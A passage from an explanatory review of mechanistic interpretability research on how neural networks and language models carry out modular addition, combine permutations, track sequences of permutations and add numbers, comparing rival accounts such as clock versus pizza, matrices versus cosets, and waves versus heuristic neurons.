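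To test whether this holds beyond a few networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. (Their main text gives this as the total for four designs, but their appendix gives it as the number for each.) Two of the designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention and received the embeddings either added together or side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. If a neuron's phases are equal, that pair should have a = b.

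Most neurons were at or near a = b in both kinds of transformer and in the network that adds its embeddings, but they were widely scattered in the side-by-side network. This supports the narrower part of the claim, that the first layer of a network with learned attention looks much more like a pizza than a clock.

The researchers also trained networks with up to three layers and counted the holes in each shape. Both transformer designs mostly had a disc in the first layer and moved towards a circle in later layers. The final circle is weak evidence that clock and pizza are one algorithm, because any network that gives the right answers should arrange its logits by a + b.

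### Where the two designs still differ

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, and reported the results in an appendix. They compared designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to 0 when two sets of measurements have the same distribution.

| Designs compared | Neurons' preferred inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
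|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

(The first figure is 0.024 in one of the paper's captions and 0.034 in its table.) The two transformers are nearly the same in their neurons' preferred inputs and fairly similar in distance irrelevance, but they differ clearly in gradient symmetricity. The appendix concludes that they are "very close to each other under all metrics", but the discrepancy of 0.77 in gradient symmetricity does not support that.

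However, the discrepancy measures how easy it is to tell two groups apart, not how large the difference between them is. A small difference can produce a high discrepancy if the networks in each group are very consistent. Gradient symmetricity puts constant attention further from added embeddings than learned attention is, even though a head with constant attention can only add. So the 0.77 shows that learned attention usually has a detectable effect on the gradients, but not how much of the computation it does.

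Networks with learned attention vary widely on both measures, and some look like networks with constant attention. Zhong and colleagues had already found one such network by making it very wide. So a network's design doesn't determine which algorithm it learns.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain the difference partly by second-order terms. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons combine their two waves with a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. They describe attention here as a weak non-linearity that adds a little of the clock to a layer that mostly follows the pizza. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues say that both designs contain both patterns, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. That claim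 is easier to defend than the claim that the circuits are identical.

One of Zhong and colleagues' results is still hard to explain with a disc alone. When they kept only one circle in Model B, their network with learned attention, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the two numbers, and the logits for the right answers varied with the sum but not the difference. The pizza algorithm should do badly on nearly opposite numbers in this test, because removing the other circles also removes the partner circle that could compensate, so something else in Model B must distinguish these pairs.

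Attention is the obvious candidate for explaining Model B, although this is a conjecture. If a head gives a and b unequal weights, the result lies on the line between them but away from the midpoint. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) would then no longer land on the same point, so later layers could tell them apart. All the points would still lie within the disc, so a disc-shaped cloud of points is compatible with attention doing some useful multiplication.

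Nanda and colleagues' original network also looked like a mixture, since its attention heads multiplied the inputs at only two of its five frequencies. The evidence still supports the claims that some heads multiply and that networks with constant attention run the pizza algorithm, but it has weakened the claim that learned attention normally produces a clock.

As procedures, the clock and the pizza differ in kind, because the clock multiplies its inputs and the pizza averages them. Trained networks, however, seem to differ mostly in degree, according to how much multiplication their attention contributes.

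### From the disc to the answer

If both kinds of transformer start from something close to a disc, the MLP performs most of the remaining computation. As the previous section explained, it can double the midpoint's angle by adding up the outputs of many neurons whose individual errors largely cancel. He et al. work out which errors cancel, but their network adds its inputs by design, so it can't show what attention does.

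Suppose a neuron has phase φ on its input side and so 2φ on its output side. If it squares its input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, its contribution to the logit for answer c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Inside the brackets, only cos(w(a+b−c)) is the same for every neuron of that frequency, and it is largest at the right answer. The other two terms depend on φ, so they bias neurons with different phases towards different answers. When the phases are evenly spread, these biases cancel and the common term remains. He et al. call this majority voting. With squared inputs, three neurons per frequency with phases 120° apart are enough for the biases to cancel exactly.

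He and colleagues also explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's weights contain a small random amount of every frequency. All of them grow, but a frequency grows fastest if it starts large and its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. The fastest one soon dominates the neuron. Later, if the network trains on only part of the data, weight decay removes what is left of the others.

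The same neuron can end up with different frequencies in two training runs by chance, but few people would say that the two networks run different algorithms for that reason. Everyone who compares networks ignores some differences, and the dispute is about which ones to ignore.

### The same algorithm at which level?

Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for the steps that a network carries out with its circles. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, including how the frequencies combine. One can therefore consistently call clocks and pizzas different algorithms in the first sense and the same algorithm in the second. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, nearly does this when it cites the pizza as proof that the task has multiple algorithmic solutions and then credits the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem with unifying all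 the known ones.

McCracken and colleagues place their unifying account at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. If that is right, their account doesn't compete with the clock and the pizza, which describe the steps. But their template requires waves and a small number of frequencies, which is more specific than a statement of the problem, so it is better described as a coarse description of the algorithm.

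Any two procedures that compute the same function will look the same if the description is coarse enough. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come close to this when they extend their claim to all four designs. They propose that every design approximates the same map from a torus to a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

When x₁ and x₂ are the cosine and sine of one angle, and x₃ and x₄ are those of another, the map gives the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum. The map is therefore modular addition, written for points on circles. Any accurate network with circular embeddings must approximate it in some way. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the designs differ in their intermediate representations, but different intermediate steps normally make two algorithms different.

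They also point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This is correct, but the projection loses information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc. A network that has only the disc must distinguish them some other way, such as by using a second frequency. Calling the two representations the same therefore hides a difference that affects what the rest of the network has to do.

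The narrower claim about transformers is more informative because it could easily have been false. The points for networks with learned attention formed a disc, but they could have formed a circle.

The best description depends on what someone wants to predict. The number of frequencies may be enough to estimate how well a network separates right answers from wrong ones. Predicting which sums get the lowest logits requires the distance factor, and therefore knowing to what extent the network follows the pizza. Researchers could measure how much a trained transformer relies on the clock by fixing its attention weights at equal values and changing nothing else. The network's error should rise sharply if attention does the multiplying, and barely change if the MLP does nearly all the computation.

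## Combining permutations: rival readings and a clearer separation

Researchers have also trained networks to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. This work has led to one dispute about how a network combines two permutations and another about how a language model combines a long sequence of them.

### Permutations of three objects

Three objects, A, B and C, have six possible orders, so there are six permutations, counting the one that changes nothing. Suppose one permutation swaps the first two positions and another swaps the last two. Starting from ABC, the first swap gives BAC, and the second then gives BCA. In the reverse order, the swaps give ACB and then CAB. The order of the operations therefore matters, unlike in addition.

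Any permutation can be broken down into swaps. For a given permutation, the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and this is called its parity. BCA takes two swaps, so it is even, while BAC takes one, so it is odd.

Most experiments use five objects, which have 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 possible pairs. The networks in the first dispute have an embedding for each input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and 120 logits.

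### Multiplying matrices or testing cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. For the example above, with semicolons between rows, the matrices are

P (swap the first two) = [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1]

Q (swap the last two) = [1 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 0]

QP (P, then Q) = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0]

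Multiplying QP by the column A, B, C gives B, C, A. To score a candidate answer with matrix R, the network would compute

score = trace(Q P R⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and R⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes R. For these matrices, the score is the number of positions where the candidate matches the right answer, so BCA scores 3.

Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The 3×3 matrices can be made smaller, because none of them changes a column of three equal numbers. Removing this unchanged part lowers every score by 1 and leaves 2×2 matrices, which can't be broken down further. For five objects, the networks mostly use a set of 4×4 matrices called the standard representation, and a single number, +1 or −1, for parity. Chughtai and colleagues treat the clock algorithm as a special case in which the matrices rotate a circle.

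In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and concluded that it tests which cosets the answer belongs to. The simplest cosets here are sets of permutations that put a given object in a given position. For example, BAC and BCA form the coset with B first.

To test whether B ends up first, a neuron needs one fact about each permutation: where the first one moves B, and which position the second one moves to the front. B ends up first if these positions match. The neuron can check this by giving positions 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2 for the first permutation, and the opposite values for the second:

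- **Is B first?** The first swap moves B to position 1 (value 2), and the second leaves position 1 alone (value −2). The sum is 0, so the answer is yes.
- **Is A first?** The first swap moves A to position 2 (value 0), and the second leaves position 1 alone (value −2). The sum is −2, so the answer is no.

ReLU turns −2 into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this case. When either neuron is active, the network lowers the logits of all candidates that put the object in that position. Three objects require nine such tests.

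| Candidate | Matrix score | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| BCA (right answer) | 3 | 0 |
| BAC, ACB or CBA | 1 | 2 |
| ABC or CAB | 0 | 3 |

The matrix score is always three minus the number of failed tests. If every failed test lowers a logit by the same amount, the two methods rank the candidates identically, with the same gaps between their scores. Logits that match the matrix formula are therefore poor evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

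### The evidence on each side

Chughtai and colleagues had evidence from the embeddings and the hidden layer as well as the logits. In their main network, the standard representation and parity accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings. They could also recover the matrix for the combined permutation almost exactly from the hidden layer's activations. When they removed the part of the activations that carried this matrix, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that carried only the separate inputs made no difference. The matrix formula explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits.

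This is good evidence that the combined matrix can be read from the hidden layer and that the network depends on it, but it doesn't show how the neurons produce the matrix.

Stander and colleagues examined individual neurons before the ReLU. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, each input's contribution to a neuron usually took only a few distinct values, one for each coset. For most neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. The matrix account doesn't predict the pattern, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication except for parity, where the matrices are single numbers.

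They also tested their account with interventions. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the matching values from cancelling, but reversing both should do no harm. The results matched these predictions, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the results would probably have matched even if the account were wrong. They repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, such a network has no exact cosets to test, only the approximate ones described in the previous section.

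| Intervention | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the loss fell, which they considered especially strong evidence for the coset account. But the loss also fell in the addition networks. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed them is only weak evidence for it over its rivals.

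### An account that includes both findings

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The matrices of a representation can shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. They call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for the representation. With three objects, the 2×2 matrices shuffle the corners of an equilateral triangle. With five, the standard representation shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

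In their account, each neuron follows one vector for each input and projects it onto a fixed line. Its value before ReLU is the difference between the two positions. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the coset example are, up to scale, the positions of a triangle's corners along one such line. A full circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, and all its neurons use the same line.

Such a neuron's weights come from the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Its input from each permutation depends only on where that permutation sends one vector, so the input is the same for all permutations in a coset, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any input function with both properties must have this form.

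Rearranging their formula for the whole circuit shows how close it comes to matrix multiplication:

score = trace(Q M P R⁻¹)

M is a fixed matrix that depends on the ρ-set and the line. If M were the identity matrix, this would be the formula Chughtai and colleagues proposed. For three objects and the evenly spaced values above, M is not the identity, but their formula still explains 80% of the variation in the scores. A fit of 84.8% is therefore compatible with a network that only approximates matrix multiplication.

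The ρ-set account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another set of 4×4 matrices, although matrices of the same size ought to be about equally complex. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. When all the representations of five-object permutations are ranked by how often networks learn them, the order matches the size of their smallest ρ-sets, not the size of their matrices.

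### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than a good fit, so they used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced it on networks that pick the largest number in a list. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. For permutations, the method has four steps:

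1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the idealised network's right answer beats its best wrong answer. In the ρ-set account this margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. Use the weights to put an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

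The share of pairs counted in the last step is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the limit will be large and few pairs will pass, so the guaranteed minimum will be low but still valid. Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained to combine permutations of five objects.

| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Networks guaranteed at least 95% | Average time |
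|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | all | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 45% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | none | not reported |

The matrix account has no separate figure. It doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from it.

The average of 50.4% is misleading, because most networks had a guarantee close to either 100% or zero. On inspection, 55 networks fitted the ρ-set account, and their average guarantee was 91.7%. In the other 45, either the neurons did not all use the same line or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The account did worse on some other tasks, failing to fit 48% of networks trained on four objects and 78% of those trained on only the even permutations of five.

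The coset account's score of zero means that the account is too incomplete to guarantee any accuracy, at least by this method. Stander and colleagues did not specify the exact values that neurons assign to cosets, so the proof had to assume worst-case values. Wu and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh, and that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. All 100 networks also showed both patterns reported in the earlier papers.

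A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because it covers every pair it counts and comes directly from the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing accuracy and simplicity together. The time saved is modest here, though, and the 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding each network's ρ-sets. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that researchers have had to write them by hand.

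*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two earlier accounts. Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron used only one representation, even though many cosets would allow a mixture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training, every neuron almost certainly converges on a single representation. The result holds for every finite group (a set of operations that, like permutations, can be combined and undone).

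The two original readings were less opposed than they seemed, because the matrix account describes roughly what the hidden layer computes and the coset account describes what individual neurons respond to. Neither explained how the neurons work together. The ρ-set account does, but for only about half of the five-object networks.

### Four ways to follow a long shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. (They are not the Li and colleagues who trained Othello-GPT.) After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects. Most experiments started from a pretrained Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers.

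Before looking inside the models, they wrote down four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- **Sequential:** each layer applies one more permutation, so a sequence of eight takes seven layers.
- **Parallel:** a fixed number of layers handles a sequence of any length. There is a known method for three objects, but complexity theory suggests that five objects need more layers as the sequence grows.
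- **Associative:** one layer combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on. Eight permutations take three layers and 100 take seven. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same.
- **Parity-associative:** early layers work out the parity of the result by counting the odd permutations. Later layers work out the rest by the associative method.

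Li and colleagues used linear probes and activation patching to tell the four algorithms apart. They trained the probes at each layer to read the current order and its parity. For the patching, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model on the altered sequence, and restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer. If the original answer came back, the model was still relying on those positions for information about the first permutation.

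| Algorithm | Longest sequence whose result a probe can read | Parity probe | Positions to restore to get the original answer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | grows by one with each layer | no better than the order probe would suggest | grows by one with each layer |
| Parallel | any length after a fixed number of layers | the same | very few at first, then no partial restoration works |
| Associative | doubles with each layer | no better than the order probe would suggest | doubles with each layer |
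| Parity-associative | doubles with each layer | any length after a few layers | doubles, but after the early layers this can't restore the parity |

### Two kinds of model

For both three and five objects, the trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Every model that looked associative in the probing results also looked associative under patching. No model matched the sequential or parallel algorithm. As with Othello, a purely sequential method would need more layers than the model has.

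Parity-associative and associative models differ most clearly in where probes can read parity. In parity-associative models of three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right order a probability of roughly one third, as expected if only parity is encoded there, because three of the six orders are even and three are odd. In associative models, probes could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

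The parity-associative models also had some early attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations, which is useful for counting them. For permutations of three objects, the strongest such head showed this preference at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model.

The two groups also generalised differently. Both were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Associative models began to fail on the order and its parity at the same length, while parity-associative models still got the parity right on sequences too long for them to get the order right. Associative models usually generalised better to long sequences. When Li and colleagues trained several models on gradually longer sequences, only those that became associative could go from 25 permutations to 50 without further training.

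Chance strongly influences which algorithm a model learns, and changing only the order of the training data can switch it. But the researchers could also steer the choice by first training Pythia models to predict parity. This made the models parity-associative, including pretrained ones that would normally have become associative.

### Why this comparison worked

In the dispute over matrices and cosets, each group found a pattern, proposed an algorithm to explain it and collected evidence that mostly fitted the other algorithm too. Li and colleagues started with the rival algorithms and worked out what each implied for every layer. These implications differ most in the middle layers, where the researchers measured. Probes and patching also have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to both point to the same wrong algorithm.

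Li and colleagues say that these signatures are necessary for an algorithm but not sufficient. An algorithm that nobody listed could produce the same pattern. The results show the order in which a model combines permutations, but not how a layer combines two of them. An associative model could use matrices, cosets or something else for that step, so the earlier dispute over matrices and cosets could arise again for each layer.

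Later work raises doubts about how general the learned procedure is. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers to combine permutations of five objects and found that they seemed to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. A single associative procedure should share most of its steps between lengths. These findings don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who trained their models to give the order after every permutation rather than only the final result. Training on the intermediate orders may encourage a shared procedure.

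*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tested a design with the associative method built in. Its error rate stayed very low on sequences much longer than those it was trained on, and it outperformed GPT-2 and Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. If an ordinary transformer reused one combining step in every layer, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 permutations. The associative models that Li and colleagues trained failed at far fewer, probably because each layer has its own weights and training on 100 permutations doesn't require the model to learn how to combine longer blocks.

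## How general-purpose language models add numbers

The researchers in the last two sections mostly trained networks only on the task they wanted to study. A general-purpose language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text, and it learns ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap around.

How a model splits numbers into tokens limits the methods it can use to add them. Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for every whole number up to 999, so when adding 36 and 59 they read each number as one token and have to produce 95 in one step. Google's Gemma and Mistral's models split numbers into digits and write the answer from the left, starting with the digit that can depend on carries from all the others. The studies below concern models that answer without writing out any working.

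### Three ways to reach 95

According to the schoolbook account, a model adds the units, carries if necessary, and then adds the tens. For 36 + 59, the units add up to 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is then 3 + 5 + 1, or 9.

According to the periodic account, the model does ordinary addition with an extended version of the clock algorithm, adding angles on several circles at once without needing a carry. On a circle of period 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit. The angles for 36 and 59 are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, and 180° is the position of numbers ending in 5. On a circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95.

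The table gives the clock's scores for some candidates, with four periods weighted equally.

| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circle with the long period barely separates 95 from 94, but those with short periods separate them easily. No circle separates 95 from 195, so the model also needs some other measure of size.

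In the heuristic account, the model uses many separate rules, each raising the logits of a set of numbers. One rule might favour sums between 80 and 100, another odd numbers, and a third numbers ending in 5. The right answer gets the highest logit because it satisfies the most rules.

A wrong answer of 85 would fit all three accounts. The schoolbook method gives 85 if the carry is lost, the table has it as a close alternative, and it satisfies all three example rules. Researchers therefore had to look inside the models to tell the accounts apart.

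### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of the paper's detailed analysis concerns GPT-J.

When they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, its activations after the first layer varied in waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found a component that grew roughly in proportion to the number, and they added a period of 100, partly because people count in tens. Together these give nine quantities for each number a:

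a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. To test whether the model uses it, they changed the first number in a sum and ran GPT-J on the new sum. They replaced the activations at that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they also substituted the actual activations, their first nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

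| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect, clearly more than the other approximations do. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For multiplication and division, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the activations contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

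Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. At some layers, a helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the activations better than 27 principal components did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into a helix for the sum. They suspect that this step multiplies cosines and sines, as the clock does. The pizza algorithm also starts and ends with numbers on circles, and it differs from the clock only in the step they could not isolate. The evidence therefore supports a periodic method but doesn't show that it is the clock.

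### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their third model is a close relative of Llama3-8B. The two conclusions therefore conflict directly, although each group did its most detailed work on a different model.

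Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. From layer 16 onwards, a linear probe could read the answer at the last position. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were needed for good performance.

Many of these neurons responded to recognisable patterns. One was highly active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to remainders, to particular digits, or to just one of the two numbers. The researchers listed such patterns and assigned a neuron to one if the problems that activated the neuron and the problems that fit the pattern overlapped by at least about 60%. This classified 91% of the most important neurons.

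Next, they took one rule at a time and removed all the neurons assigned to it. Accuracy fell more on problems that the rule covers than on other problems, dropping by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at the end of training and at every earlier checkpoint they tested.

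The labels explain the model's mistakes less well. If the model fails when too few rules apply, the problems it gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons, but they had slightly more on average. The matching neurons did add slightly less to the right answer's logit on those problems. This gives the account some support, but the evidence comes from only 50 correct and 50 incorrect problems.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons for sums written in symbols, as word problems or as Python code. When a model solved a sum in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. However, the copied activations came from layers where the answer is already readable, so copying them may have given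 the model the answer rather than helped it calculate. The result shows that the models represent answers in the same way across formats, but it is weaker evidence that they also calculate them in the same way.

### Whether waves and rules are rivals

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to each neuron's input, before its nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns in its output. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 100 that peaks at 1 when the sum is 95, and the neuron is active only when the wave is above 0.9. For sums between 10 and 150, the neuron will be active only from 88 to 102, and a researcher who saw only its output would say it follows a rule for that range. If the period were 10 instead, the neuron would be active only for sums ending in 5 and would seem to follow a rule about the last digit.

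The finding that 91% of important neurons follow rules about ranges, remainders and digits doesn't count against the periodic account. Evidence about individual neurons was inconclusive for Othello too, because even an exact procedure would need many neurons that each check one local pattern.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence that the two descriptions fit together. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86%.

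The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the directions that encode the sum at its own period. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. For example, one responds to odd sums and another to even ones, and removing those two shifts probability towards neighbouring numbers. But the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the right position on a circle, so the rule-like neurons in this layer jointly perform the computation that the waves describe.

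The same neurons also help with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations from the month question into an unrelated addition, which made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The periodic account can explain the 114 answers, because all six periods divide 100 and so can't distinguish 14 from 114.

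Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months on a circle of twelve, but it doesn't seem to answer by moving around that circle. No such circle can be found at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a related finding, that models with similar periodic representations of numbers can differ in how those representations function.

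Feucht and colleagues also looked at how Llama's neurons combine their inputs. Each one multiplies two values read from the residual stream, which GPT-J's neurons do not do. On questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a value that depended on the starting point by one that depended on the number to be added, which is the kind of multiplication the clock requires. But on plain addition, both values depended on both numbers, so the clock's multiplication has still not been isolated there.

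The remaining conflict is over whether the neurons do anything important that waves can't describe. In the closest test of this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves and removed the other neurons, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs. The loss could be due to neurons following rules that aren't periodic, or to waves that fit the inputs imprecisely. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and these are hard to describe with a few waves.

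A fair comparison would replace the outputs of the same GPT-J neurons first with thresholded waves and then with idealised rules about ranges and remainders. Both versions would need the same number of adjustable parameters and would have to be tested on sums not used for fitting. If the waves preserved nearly all the accuracy, there would be little reason to keep a separate list of rules. If only the rules did, the periodic account would be missing part of the model's method. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons rather than replacing them with their rules, which shows that the neurons matter but not that the rules describe what they do.

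The algorithm for addition could also differ between models, and one model could use both heuristics and exact computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that the two can coexist in a single model, though it examines comparisons rather than sums.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, computed 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, many of them easy to interpret and most inactive at any given time. They then mapped how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

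The map had two main paths:

- **Size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The first path's estimate needs to be accurate only to within about five, because the second path supplies the exact last digit. There is no separate carry step, since the rough estimate already includes what the units digits add.

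These paths resemble both other accounts. The last-digit path has the same function as a circle of period 10, and the size path has the same function as a long period or a range rule. However, the feature for 6 and 9 is effectively an entry in a memorised addition table, and nothing in the map shows the model adding angles.

Interventions on the original model supported the last-digit path. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year, in this case 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact. Suppressing those for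 a final 9 changed it to 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

The diagram makes the evidence look more complete than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, which are of all kinds, and that even when it succeeds, it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Carrying without the schoolbook method

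Some models seem to work on the columns separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds digit and copied their activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, so copying the activations of the units neurons from the second sum into the first should give 573.

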